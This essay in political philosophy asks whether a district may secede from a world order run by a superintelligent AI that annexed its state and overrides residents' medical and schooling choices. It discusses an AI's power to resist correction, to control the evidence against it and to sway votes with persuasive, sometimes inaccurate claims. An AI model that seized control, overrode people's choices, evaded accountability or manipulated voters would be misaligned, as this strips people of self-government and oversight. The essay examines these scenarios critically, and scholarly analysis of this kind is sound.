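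On its own, this ground favours an order that never promises anything. In 2021, Buchanan considered closing this gap by adding another ground, the refusal to enter negotiations that might lead to autonomy when the group has a "reasonable claim" to it. Whether this ground applies depends partly on what makes a claim reasonable. As Seymour explains, Buchanan doesn't think any group has a general right to self-government, but a group can acquire a right to it as a remedy, for instance when the state denies its members the freedom to practise their religion or hold their ceremonies. The annexation might give the district such a claim, and so might the order's control of medicine and schooling, if that control wrongs anyone. But the order can't have refused to negotiate if the district has never asked it to.

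### Seymour's longer list of injustices

Seymour agrees with Buchanan that only an injustice can justify unilateral secession, but thinks Buchanan's list of injustices is too short. He argues that states are never culturally neutral, because they impose the majority's language, institutions and public history on everyone. Respecting minority nations therefore requires giving them some control over their own institutions. They have this right to internal self-determination even if nobody has wronged them before, and a state that denies it commits an injustice that can justify leaving.

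Seymour finds support in the United Nations' 1970 declaration on friendly relations among states. It says that nothing in its principle of self-determination authorises anyone to break up a state that respects the equal rights and self-determination of peoples and has a government representing the whole population. He infers that a state which doesn't respect these rights may lose this protection. This is plausible but doesn't strictly follow, because the declaration could withhold permission to break up states that meet its conditions without granting permission to break up those that don't. He also acknowledges that the declaration is not a binding convention.

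A world order with one school system and one set of institutions could be the largest imposition of this kind in history. Seymour allows that internal self-determination can take weaker or stronger forms. In the weakest, a people elects representatives, and enough of them hold important positions in the central government. He thinks that could be adequate for two nations of equal size sharing a state. It would not help 400,000 people among 8 billion. Their proportional share of a 1,000-member world parliament would be a twentieth of a seat, and the parliament might not have the final say. They would need the stronger form, a government of their own with real powers.

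Seymour thinks a longer list of grounds is more likely to reduce secessions than to encourage them, though a defender of Buchanan could object to this. He reasons that if an international body made states grant autonomy to their minority nations, fewer of those nations would want to leave. He adds that Buchanan's version may be more destabilising, since it offers secession to any wronged cultural group, including religious and linguistic groups, not only to nations.

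Even on Seymour's theory, the district's case is incomplete. He gives the right to secede only to nations, whose members must share a public language, institutions and history, and see themselves as a nation. The old state of 10 million probably met that description, but it isn't clear that the district does. He also wants an independent body to check that serious leaders with popular support have pressed the demand for "quite a long time". In his view, a people can't hastily make itself a nation and then claim that the state has denied its rights.

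### Does the theory favour whoever holds the land?

Critics complain that remedial-right theory is biased towards existing states, because it makes secessionists prove a serious injustice but lets the state keep whatever territory it happens to have. One reader of Bertram's post asked whether the Slovaks would have had no right to independence if the Czechs had objected just to be difficult. Sanjaume adds that theories of democracy rarely explain why a particular set of people should form one political unit, and that war and conquest have usually decided who does. His criticism is mainly about democracies that contain several nations. Where there is extreme oppression and no democracy, he thinks an injustice is enough to justify leaving.

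Under a world order, a presumption in favour of the existing holder of territory would cover the whole planet. The order could require all 8 billion people it governs to prove a grievance before leaving, and no rival state would exist to benefit from the same presumption.

Buchanan can reply that his theory bases a state's claim to its territory on justice, not merely on being there first. The theory also begins by presuming that states have valid claims if international law accepts them as legitimate. An order that had absorbed every other state would have no neighbours to recognise it, so it would have to show that it rules justly and acquired the territory properly. This reply helps people in annexed countries most. A region whose old state joined the order freely, and which has been governed decently since, would still have no right to leave just because it wanted to. Remedial theorists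 accept that result, while choice theorists think it gives too little weight to self-government.

Sanjaume raises a different worry, that letting victims of state violence secede may tempt radical secessionists to provoke such violence. That temptation would probably be weaker under the order, because an AI that can disarm a whole state without bloodshed should be able to contain a riot without a massacre. Radicals could then seldom provoke the atrocity they needed.

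### Trying autonomy first

The last-resort condition normally requires a group to seek a lesser remedy before it secedes. For the district, that remedy is autonomy within the order. Besides control of its clinics and schools, the district could ask for the power to make its own laws on related matters, and for courts that could enforce the arrangement against the order.

It isn't obvious that people whose country was stolen should have to do this. If a thief takes a woman's house and offers her the use of one room, she can surely refuse and demand the house back. Seymour reports that Buchanan accepts secession after an annexation only if there is no other solution. The encyclopedia mentions the last-resort requirement when discussing how victims of abuse acquire a claim to territory, but not when discussing people reclaiming territory over which they were sovereign. A restored government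 of the old state could cite that difference to justify skipping this step. The district has a weaker case for skipping it because it was never sovereign on its own.

The district would lose little by asking for autonomy, and any answer would affect its case for seceding. If the order agreed and honored the agreement, the residents would have much of what they wanted, and secession would be harder to justify. If it agreed and later took the powers back, they could cite the broken agreement, as Kosovo could after 1989. If it refused to talk, they could appeal to the ground Buchanan considered in 2021 or to Seymour's theory. The order could also stall, although a superintelligent AI that can answer a proposal in seconds would have little excuse for taking years. In case it did stall, the district would need to set a reasonable deadline and keep a record of every offer.

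Autonomy is insecure here because the order could revoke it at any time and the district couldn't resist. Regions of ordinary states face a milder version of this problem. It would help if the order could bind itself in a way outsiders could verify, but verification is difficult when one party knows so much more than the other.

### When the accused keeps the records

A remedial theory is useful only to the extent that somebody can establish whether the order abused people, whether it had a good reason to disarm the old state, and whether it negotiated honestly. The order would be the accused party, but it would also hold most of the evidence, including the archives of the state it absorbed, and would be far better than anyone else at analysing it.

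The order's reports would be of little use, despite its superior knowledge, unless people had reason to think it would admit wrongdoing. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the order has secretly violated rights somewhere, and a 90% chance that it would deny this if it had. An innocent order would always deny it. After hearing the denial, the observer should still put the chance of a violation at about 9%.

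The district can establish some of the facts in its case itself. The order annexed its state in public, and living residents remember it. If the district asks for autonomy, it can keep its own copy of the request and the reply. The order has a much greater advantage when outsiders can't easily check a claim, such as the claim that the old state was months away from a catastrophe. It would be fair to make the order prove such claims with evidence that independent people can examine, and to discount them if it refuses. Courts often do something similar when a party withholds documents that only it has. Seymour's independent international body would be well suited to hear the evidence, but under a world order somebody would first have to make such a body independent of the AI.

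### The district's claim today

Under Buchanan's theory, the district does not yet have a right to secede. Its grievance about the annexation is recent and probably sound, unless the order can show that it had to absorb the old state as well as disarm it. But the grievance belongs to 10 million people, and the district hasn't found out what the rest of them want. It has also never asked for autonomy.

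The residents could address both problems without the order's permission by asking the other 9.6 million to release the district from any restored state and by sending the order a specific proposal for self-government. If the 9.6 million agreed and the order refused to negotiate, the district would have a strong remedial claim, even though the order had never subjected anyone there to the harms usually associated with tyranny.

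## Whether benevolent paternalism is a grievance

The district shares its complaint about the annexation with 9.6 million other people, but its complaint about medicine and schooling is its own, because the order is overriding the choices of people who live there now. The order does this for their own good, which philosophers call paternalism. Writers on secession don't appear to have asked directly whether a ruler can lose territory over paternalism.

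### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin suggests that one person acts paternalistically towards another when he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he believes this will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good. The last condition excludes some interference that residents may resent. If the order vaccinates everyone to stop an epidemic, it is also protecting each resident's neighbours, so residents who object would need an argument other than paternalism.

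Dworkin's earlier essay *Paternalism* starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that society may never coerce an adult merely for his own good. Mill allowed a bystander to seize a man who is unknowingly about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If he still wants to cross once he knows the bridge is unsafe, soft paternalists would let him go, while hard paternalists would sometimes hold him back.

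The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism as a reason for criminal laws but rejected hard paternalism. Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* traces this position to an ideal of personal sovereignty. Under this ideal, even a rash person who endangers his own life must be the one to decide, because the life is his. A soft paternalist would tell a patient everything relevant about a treatment and then accept her answer. The world order does not respect her sovereignty, because it acts on the answer it thinks she ought to have given.

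Jonathan Quong objects to the judgment behind paternalism more than to the loss of liberty. He argues that a paternalist acts on a negative judgment about someone's capacity to advance her own interests, and so diminishes her status as a free and equal citizen. *What Is Wrong with Anti-Paternalism?* (Sládeček 2024) states a similar test, under which an action is paternalistic if the person acting believes that the other lacks the rational capacity, independence or will to choose in her own interest.

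A superintelligent AI could make this judgment about every person and usually be right. An accurate judgment seems unlikely to lower anyone's moral status, since nobody thinks moral equals must be equally good at choosing. The insult would be worse if the order overrode the district's residents while letting people elsewhere choose for themselves. Even then, the residents would need to show more than an insult to justify taking territory.

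### The defence from extrapolated volition

The order's best defence is in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposes a goal for the first superintelligent AI. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because the diamond is there. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be.

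Some medical decisions are like Fred's. A man with a viral infection may ask for an antibiotic, which won't help, because he wants to recover. If the world order gives him something else, it is serving his goal and correcting a factual mistake. Dworkin calls this weak paternalism, which interferes only with the means people choose, whereas strong paternalism interferes with their ends.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated volition to her. At a short distance, she would readily agree after an explanation. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first. At a long distance, she would find her extrapolated volition incomprehensible.

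The defence that a patient would agree if she understood is most convincing when five minutes of explanation would persuade her, but then the order could explain and get her actual consent. Outside emergencies, the order needs to override her only if she has heard the explanation and still refuses, or if no explanation would make sense to her, and the defence is weaker in those cases.

Yudkowsky thinks that if a friend has heard an argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision is final. He also thinks nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests. His reasons are that humans are unreliable at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of running other people's lives. A superintelligent AI might have neither fault, and he says different precautions apply to it, so an AI-governed order could claim to be exempt from these rules.

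Other parts of the essay count against the order more directly. Yudkowsky thinks an AI should need much stronger grounds for steering people towards a particular outcome than for stopping them from doing something they would regret. He imagines it choosing a few background rules that people can learn, rather than optimising every detail of their lives. Selecting each patient's treatment and each child's lessons is much closer to optimising every detail. He also says that an AI acting on humanity's extrapolated volition would have "no moral authority", and that people who disagreed with it would have no obligation to change their minds.

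But he doesn't rule out coercion. His proposal combines the extrapolated wishes of all humanity, and he concedes that a large majority's wishes could prevail over a minority's. The order might therefore argue that its 8 billion subjects would, on reflection, want the district's children to have this schooling. That would be a different defence, because what everyone else would want doesn't show that the residents themselves would agree.

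### Whether an idealized self can answer for the actual one

Hypothetical consent seemed to add nothing to the order's claim to authority, because that claim rested entirely on how well the order rules. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, argues that hypothetical consent sometimes does matter. He compares two patients who refuse a blood transfusion, a Christian Scientist and a man who is anxious about needles. The Christian Scientist refuses because of a commitment central to who she is, while the anxious man may wish he were rid of his fear. If both arrive at the hospital unconscious, doctors have much less reason to hesitate before giving the anxious man a transfusion.

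Enoch thinks that what the Christian Scientist would have said matters even to a doctor who believes her religion is false, because the commitment is hers. So hypothetical consent can have some moral force of its own, and an AI that understood people's deepest commitments could avoid alienating them from their own lives.

Enoch distinguishes this concern about alienation from one about sovereignty, or who gets to decide. He imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. He understands the risk, but it is his body and he wants the salt. He argues that hypothetical consent can answer the concern about alienation but not the one about sovereignty. He makes this point about ethics in general, and warns that building it into political institutions would raise further problems.

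Greater accuracy wouldn't lessen the order's violation of sovereignty. Suppose it overrides two medical decisions a year for each of the district's 300,000 adults, and 99% of the time it correctly predicts what they would want if better informed. It would make 600,000 decisions a year and get 6,000 of them wrong. The residents might make far more mistakes if left alone, so the order might reduce error, but it would still be making all 600,000 decisions for them.

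In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) is more sympathetic to paternalists. He thinks paternalism is easier to justify if it appeals to the person's own true or ideal self rather than to society's values, and easiest if the person could come to accept that standard by deliberating. In his example, a riding accident leaves Mr. R. paralysed, and a few days later he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition, so an intern could reasonably argue for waiting.

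But Ben-Moshe says that if Mr. R. talks it over for a long time and still wants to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants. Continuing to appeal to his true self might be "mere bluff". Ben-Moshe also thinks doctors who override patients should have to keep explaining why to people who can hold them accountable. If some residents have understood the order's reasons and refused the same treatment for most of its twenty years in power, its claim to know their real wishes is much weaker than it was at the start.

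### Why good results may not be enough

The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone has a right to give orders because they know better. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) applies this to rule by a superintelligent AI. A doctor can know exactly which drug a patient needs without having any right to inject her with it.

Estlund also argued that reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. That argument is less convincing against a superintelligent AI, since almost everyone might agree that it is the best doctor on Earth. But they could still disagree about whether five more years of life are worth a year of unpleasant treatment.

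A second argument starts from Rawls's view that political power is legitimate only if its use can be justified to citizens in terms they can assess. Rost distinguishes two ways an AI could fail this test. Its reasoning might be opaque because humans lack the tools to inspect it, a problem that better tools might solve. Or it might be incomprehensible, so that no human could follow it even with full access. Rost expects the reasoning to be incomprehensible, because an AI limited to reasoning that humans can follow would lose its advantage.

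That conclusion seems hasty for medicine, because a patient can understand that a drug halves her risk of a stroke without understanding the chemistry, as patients do today. She can then decide whether the side effects are acceptable. Schooling is harder to justify in this way, because parents and the order may disagree about what kind of adult a child should become, and there is no agreed measure of success.

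Philip Pettit's theory of freedom supplies another objection. For Pettit, people are dominated when they are subject to a power that could interfere with them at will, whether or not it does. A slave with a kind master is still at the master's mercy. Likewise, a perfectly benevolent AI would dominate people who can't effectively contest its decisions.

On Pettit's theory, the district has a strong complaint, but so does everyone else on Earth. Secession would only partly remedy it, since the AI could still retake an independent district at any time. The theory therefore supports placing binding limits on the AI more clearly than it supports secession.

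Colonial rule is a closer historical comparison, because colonial governments often defended themselves by pointing to the hospitals and schools they built. Lea Ypi argues in "What's Wrong with Colonialism" (2013) that colonialism is distinctively wrong because it creates a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms, which even a well-run colony can do. Anna Stilz argues that people have an interest in living under institutions they can regard as their own, so alien rule can wrong them even if it is just in other respects.

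The residents of the district could say the same, since the order never negotiated the terms on which they joined. A defender of the order could answer that colonies had a privileged ruling people and the order has none, if it treats all humans alike. This weakens the comparison, but Stilz's concern remains, because residents may be unable to regard institutions as their own when somebody else imposed them and makes the final decisions. Autonomy within the order might give residents institutions they can regard as their own, though, so the argument doesn't by itself establish a right to secede.

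### The case for accepting the order's help

Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority provides the best argument that benevolent paternalism is not a grievance. It holds that an authority is legitimate if its directives help people act on reasons they already have. A woman with diabetes, for example, already has reason to control her blood sugar. If she would do this better by following the AI order's instructions than her own judgment, the order has a claim to her obedience on that subject. She must be able to check its record, but she doesn't need to understand its reasoning.

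Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI, but he doubts that people could check a superintelligent AI's record. The AI would change the world so much that they couldn't tell how things would have gone without it, and it could influence the measures they used to judge it. The worry is less serious for medicine than for schooling. People can count deaths, and they know how old their grandparents were when they died. But if the order both decides what a good education is and writes the exams, high scores are weak evidence that its schools are good.

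Raz also recognises that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing a spouse is an obvious example, and refusing treatment near the end of life seems to be another. His theory could therefore give the order authority over the dose of a drug but not over whether an adult takes the drug.

Strict remedial theorists would say that none of this justifies secession, because only violations of basic rights do. They have a good practical argument. Ordinary states make people save for retirement and wear motorcycle helmets, and if every such law justified leaving, no state would be secure.

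But people disagree about which rights are basic. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a prior right of parents to choose the kind of education their children receive. In many countries, competent adults have a legal right to refuse even life-saving treatment. The assumption that the order has violated no basic rights in the district is safe if basic rights protect people only from things like killing, torture and persecution. If they also include rights such as choosing a child's education or refusing treatment, the residents could dispute that assumption.

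### Rost's six dimensions

Rost combines several of these arguments into a framework for judging any proposal to let an AI govern. He applies it to a much more modest arrangement than a world order, in which a superintelligent AI has authority over a limited domain, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions keep every other power, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must reauthorise it periodically. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

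The arrangement still fails structurally on four of the six dimensions, meaning the problems persist however people implement it. He thinks institutional design could plausibly repair two of these, subsidiarity and resilience.

| Dimension | Main problem | What a solution would need |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can't assess reasons they can't follow | New political theory |
| Non-domination | The AI's superior ability gives it the power to interfere at will | New political theory |
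| Subsidiarity (deciding things at the lowest level that can handle them) | Powers drift upwards because the AI does everything better | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Too much depends on one system | Better institutions |
| Accountability | Overseers can't independently judge the AI's performance | Technical progress, at least in part |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | Nobody has shown how to guarantee this in an AI able to resist | Technical progress |

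The repair for subsidiarity would be clear limits on the AI's powers, enforced by independent reviewers, and the repair for resilience would be several AIs that check one another. Rost also observes that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination tend to fail together under a superintelligent AI, because all three depend on people being able to evaluate what it does. By contrast, a central bank can be secretive and still answer to a legislature that understands monetary policy and can replace its governor.

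One might object that Rost's criteria come from democratic theory, so an AI beyond human understanding was always likely to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same criteria, which suggests the criteria aren't rigged. The reply is fair, but someone who cares mainly about outcomes could still reject the criteria. Rost also accepts that if an AI's reasoning were merely opaque, rather than beyond human understanding, its lack of legitimacy would become a technical problem.

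The order would presumably do worse than Rost's example, since it has no limited domain. Subsidiarity matters most to the district because it is partly a principle of self-government. Communities may reasonably want to run their own affairs even if a higher authority would run them better. But a mere right to object might not protect them. In 2012, twelve national parliaments formally objected that a proposed European Union law on collective action violated subsidiarity. The European Commission withdrew the proposal but didn't accept their argument, and the rules allowed it to keep the proposal.

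### A graded test

These arguments show that benevolent paternalism can wrong people, but not how much of it would justify secession. The following test is an inference from them, not one that a published theory of secession proposes. It has four parts:

- **Importance.** Overriding a choice about someone's body, death, religion or children is worse than overriding a choice about dosage or school timetables.
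- **Persistence.** The wrong grows if the order keeps overriding people after they have understood its reasons and had time to reconsider.
- **Contest.** It is less serious if residents can appeal to a body that the AI doesn't control, and sometimes win.
- **Cure.** If autonomy within the order would end the interference, residents should seek autonomy before they secede.

A trivial interference shouldn't justify secession however long it lasts. An important one that persists with no independent way to appeal it is a serious injustice, but it justifies secession only if autonomy within the order couldn't remedy it or the order won't reliably grant that autonomy. Strict remedial theorists would reject secession even then, unless the interference also violated a basic right.

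### Medicine for adults

For adults, whether benevolent paternalism is a grievance depends on what the order overrides. A man who can't get a useless antibiotic has little to complain about. But a woman of 85 might refuse a treatment that would probably give her ten more years, having thought about it and decided she doesn't want them. If the order treats her anyway, it is imposing its own view of how long a life should be, or at best a guess about what a different version of her would want.

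Her complaint is serious, particularly if the order has treated people this way for twenty years and no independent body hears appeals. Lillehammer's *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case* explains that a common justification for requiring competent adults' consent is their capacity to govern themselves, and nothing suggests that she lacks it. An AI's superintelligence doesn't make her incompetent, any more than a surgeon's brilliance would.

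But autonomy would probably solve the problem. If the district ran its own clinics, they could offer the order's treatments and let patients refuse them. This wouldn't work if the order supplied its treatments only to clinics that followed its instructions.

### Medicine and schooling for children

Paternalism is easier to justify towards the district's 100,000 children. Mill thought the burden of proof lay with those who support paternalism towards an adult, but with those who oppose it towards a child. Many legal systems already let doctors give children blood transfusions that the family's religion forbids, and a parent's sovereignty over her own life doesn't extend to refusing life-saving treatment for her child. Parents therefore have a weak grievance if the order overrides them to prevent death or serious disability. They would have a stronger one if it insisted on raising a healthy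 child's intelligence, since there is no emergency and the treatment could change who the child becomes.

The district's strongest complaint involving children is about their schooling. The order says that pupils would want its schooling if they were better informed, but what they will want as adults depends partly on how they grow up. Yudkowsky raises a version of this problem with infants, whose minds contain no plan to become ordinary adults. Children may grow up to approve of whichever schools they attended, the order's or the district's, so the order can't show that its schools are the right ones by predicting that pupils will approve of them.

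The order can still insist that children learn to read, do arithmetic and understand basic science, because they will need these things whatever they later choose. It has much less justification for controlling what they learn about religion, the purpose of life, or the annexation of their own country. Autonomy would remedy such control only if local schools could teach things the order disagrees with.

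By this test, the residents have a serious grievance, but it would justify secession only if they asked to run their own clinics and schools and the order refused without a good reason. The order could not easily dismiss such a request as ignorant if young adults supported it, because residents aged 18 to 26 have had their whole education from the order, assuming school starts at six.

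## Whether a majority vote is enough

The district's grievances don't yet justify secession, mainly because its residents have never asked for autonomy. Under choice theories, they could leave without any grievance if enough of them wanted to. Suppose the district holds a referendum, and of its 300,000 adults, 180,000 vote to leave, 60,000 vote to stay and 60,000 don't vote. Then 75% of voters, and 60% of all adults, have voted to leave.

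### From individual freedom to a vote

Harry Beran set out an early and influential choice theory in "A Liberal Theory of Secession" (1984). He argues that adults have a right to run their own lives, including the right to choose their associates. Nobody may force a person to marry or take a job, and Beran thinks membership of a state should be as voluntary as possible. Webb (2006) explains in *Is there a liberal right to secede from a liberal state?* that, on this view, a state can enforce only the claims on people that they have freely accepted. But governments need territory, so people can't each choose a different state while staying where they live. Beran therefore gives the right to secede to any territorially concentrated group and lets its majority decide.

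This step from the individual to the group is the weakest part of the argument, as Graíño Ferrer and Kühn point out in *Democracy, Free Association and Boundary Delimitation*. If 180,000 people use their freedom to leave the order, 60,000 others lose an association they wanted to keep. Beran can reply that some people will be disappointed wherever the border runs, and that majority voting keeps their number down.

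Beran also limits the right. *The right to self-determination in international politics* (Freeman, 1999) reports that he requires the new state to respect the human rights of everyone in it and to let any majority within its borders secede in turn. *Secession and Political Capacity* adds that he wants the terms to be fair, and two working governments aren't enough to ensure that. In his 1984 article, he counts it against a group if the group has a disproportionate share of the old state's resources, which is a problem for a district with so much metal, or if its departure would create an enclave. Under a world order, every inland district would be an enclave. By 1998, though, Beran accepted that his theory could produce small independent states inside larger ones.

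Daniel Philpott derives a similar right from a Kantian idea of autonomy. Political decisions shape people's lives, so people direct their own lives more fully if they share in making those decisions. A voter in an independent district would be one of 300,000, instead of one of several billion whom the AI could overrule. Webb asks what liberal reason anyone could have for leaving a state that already protects autonomy. That is a good question about Canada, but it doesn't apply to an order in which an AI makes the final decisions, because Webb defines a liberal state as a functioning democracy.

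Christopher Wellman compares secession to divorce, which doesn't require one spouse to prove that the other behaved badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him a right to secede based on freedom of association. Webb, however, reads Wellman's 2005 book as arguing that neither consent nor free association can support the right, because the need to prevent harm can override both, and that self-determination is valuable in itself. Wellman argues that anyone who denies this value might have to accept annexation or colonisation that exploits nobody.

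The order's bloodless takeover is very close to the example Wellman needs. Webb objects that the argument is circular, because annexation seems wrong only to people who already value self-determination. But people can be surer that the takeover was wrong than they are of any theory about why, and it's reasonable to treat that judgment as evidence. The order could better reply that annexation is wrong because it destroys a state people already have. That reason again supports restoring the old state rather than creating a new one.

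Wellman also explains how a vote could defeat the order's claim to the land. He thinks a state may claim territory only because it needs the territory to govern. The order could easily govern everyone else without so small a district, so if the residents can govern themselves, it has little ground for overriding the majority's wishes. Wellman requires only that the new government be good enough, so the order can't refuse just because it would govern better. This matters here because a superintelligent AI would always govern better than the residents could.

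### Nations and people who reject AI rule

Other primary-right theorists think the group matters more than the vote. Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz give the right to "encompassing groups", whose common culture shapes much of their members' lives. People belong to these groups without having to qualify. David Miller says nations have a "strong claim" to independence, partly because members of a nation have special duties to one another and need institutions to fulfil them. Critics reply that almost every state contains several nations, often claiming the same land, and that giving each one a right to secede could encourage some to drive others out.

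People united only by their rejection of AI rule wouldn't qualify under either view, because they may share nothing but an opinion, which any of them could change at any time. They could become an encompassing group if, for example, they lived without AI for several generations and developed their own customs and schools. Political disagreement can also create identities. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn think this has happened in Catalonia, where they say politics now tends to shape identity more than culture does. But a national theorist would probably still give the right to the old state's whole population, not to the district.

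The idea of a permanent minority fits opponents of AI rule better. The encyclopedia's clearest case is a group with a fundamentally different understanding of what the state is for, such as believers in theocracy under a secular government. People who think humans should always make the final decisions are in a similar position. Anna Stilz, who has perhaps treated the idea most fully, thinks such minorities usually deserve more autonomy but need an injustice to strengthen their case before they may secede.

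### How large a majority

When Montenegro voted on leaving its union with Serbia in 2006, the European Union insisted that at least 55% of valid votes be in favor. About 55.5% were, roughly 2,000 votes more than required. Turnout was about 86%, so slightly under half of all registered voters voted to leave.

The district's majority is much larger. Even if all 60,000 non-voters had voted against secession, 60% would have supported it. The district's vote would fail only under an unusually demanding rule.

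| Rule | Votes needed to leave | Result with 180,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of votes cast | 120,001 | Passes |
| 55% of votes cast | 132,000 | Passes |
| More than half of all adults | 150,001 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 160,000 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of all adults | 200,000 | Fails |

The encyclopedia questions why a simple majority should be enough for secession when some constitutions, including that of the United States, require larger majorities for amendments. A higher threshold also makes a region less likely to leave because of a passing mood. But Beran's argument favours a simple majority, because a higher threshold can leave more people in a state they dislike than secession would.

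A high threshold for secession is harder to justify in an AI-governed order than in Canada or Spain, because it protects the status quo and nobody in the district voted to join the order. Leaving might also be easier to reverse than staying, since the order could readmit the district at any time, while a district that stayed might never get another referendum. However, any early deaths caused by losing the order's medicine would be irreversible. A second vote a year later would guard against a passing mood while still letting a majority decide.

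### Who gets to vote

All these percentages assume that the district's adults are the right electorate. If the order held a referendum of its 8 billion subjects, the district's 180,000 votes would be about 0.002% of the population. In a referendum of the former state, they would be 2.4% of 7.5 million, assuming the same proportion of adults. The three referendums could produce different results even if all were free and fair.

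A vote to choose the electorate wouldn't help, because that vote would need an electorate too. The jurist Ivor Jennings remarked that the people cannot decide until someone decides who the people are. *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's complaint that the great political philosophers almost totally neglected this problem.

The order could propose that everyone affected by a new border vote on it. A chapter of *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024) argues that this "all-affected principle" doesn't produce self-determination, and that self-determination instead supports rights of individual and collective autonomy. That seems right about secession. A divorce affects children, parents and friends, but few people think they should be able to outvote the spouse who wants to leave.

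*A New Right to Secession* proposes that communities define themselves and their territory without regard to existing units, then confirm the choice in a plebiscite. But someone must draw the map before the vote, and can draw it to get a particular result. Secessionist leaders might leave out hostile neighbourhoods, or include a hostile area whose land they want if its residents are too few to block them.

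### The valley that voted to stay

One valley inside the district has 30,000 adults. In the referendum, 20,000 of them voted to stay in the order, 5,000 voted to leave and 5,000 didn't vote. So 80% of the valley's voters voted to stay, and they cast a third of the district's votes to stay.

Beran would let the valley rejoin the order. He says that once a region has won the right to secede, any area within it must be able to vote on leaving the region, and may rejoin the old state. If a larger and a smaller community disagree about borders, he gives priority to the smaller one's wish. He thinks repeated votes maximise the number of people who live in a political association they want. If the district seceded as a single unit, 180,000 voters would get what they voted for and 60,000 would not. If the valley stayed in the order, the figures would be 195,000 and 45,000.

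The district's leaders would find it hard to refuse. If they objected that the valley is too small to decide for itself, the order could make the same objection to the district with far more force, since the valley has 10% of the district's adults and the district has 0.005% of the world's people.

Secessionists have faced this problem before. Opponents of Catalan independence invented a region called Tabarnia, in the coastal area around Barcelona and Tarragona, and claimed that it had the same right to leave Catalonia that Catalonia had to leave Spain. In Canada, Stephen Harper, later prime minister, introduced a bill proposing a second question in a Quebec referendum, which would ask voters whether their own community should stay in Canada if Quebec left.

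Critics worry that groups would never stop seceding, which the lawyer Lee Buchheit called the problem of "indefinite divisibility". According to Freeman, Beran replies that war would almost always rule out a secession, though if its opponents started the war, they would be to blame. Otherwise, Beran argues, the case for freedom outweighs the worry about fragmentation. Self-interest would stop most groups from dividing further, he says, and governments could reduce the demand for secession by making concessions. Wellman adds that smaller groups are less likely to be able to run a state. But that wouldn't limit the valley, which wants to rejoin an existing government.

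Graíño Ferrer and Kühn reply that somebody must still choose the boundary of even the smallest unit before the vote. They are right that repeated voting doesn't solve Jennings's problem, although it can reduce the number of people who end up on the wrong side of a border. They also argue that people rarely choose where to live because of their neighbours' politics. If every locality could choose its state, moving house could mean changing political allegiance, and states might become less tolerant of internal differences.

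An AI could administer scattered enclaves more easily than a human government could, but if the valley stayed in the order, the AI's police and surveillance would operate inside the new state. The district could address this legitimate security concern when negotiating the valley's status, but the concern doesn't justify treating the valley as if it had voted to leave. The valley should hold its own ballot, because the referendum was about the district's future and some of the 20,000 might rather leave the order than have a border between themselves and their neighbours.

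### When the ruler can out-argue everyone

A vote is good evidence of what people want only if nobody has manipulated them, and a superintelligent AI would presumably be extremely persuasive. Current systems are already more persuasive than skilled humans in some settings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

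Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. The AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2. Debaters who returned after practising against the AI still lost by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds.

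The advantage seems to come from the number of claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the limited version made about 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. In the fourth experiment, AI also increased donations to a charity, relative to the control group, by more than three times as much as canvassers did.

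When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The charity experiment also had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

None of these experiments measured votes, and a 13-point change in agreement doesn't mean that 13% of voters would switch sides. The share of opponents who changed their minds is more relevant to a referendum. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. If the order's AI spoke to the district's 180,000 leave voters on the eve of the referendum and converted 48% of them, the order would win by 146,400 votes to 93,600. The real effect of one conversation would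 probably be smaller, because people care more about their country than about most policy proposals and would hear from both sides. But the order's AI would be far more capable than the systems in the study and could talk to residents every day, though the experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

A person's vote can still be authentic if he was argued into it. If the order truthfully tells a man that independence would shorten his life expectancy by fifteen years, and he therefore votes to stay, he has made a better-informed choice. But if he can't distinguish true claims from false ones, his vote depends on the honesty of whoever persuaded him. Independent people should be able to see what the order told voters and check it. The order should also stop campaigning well before the vote, since a waiting period does little good if the persuasion continues.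 Limiting the length and speed of its messages might help too, although a superintelligent AI could still be very persuasive in a few words.

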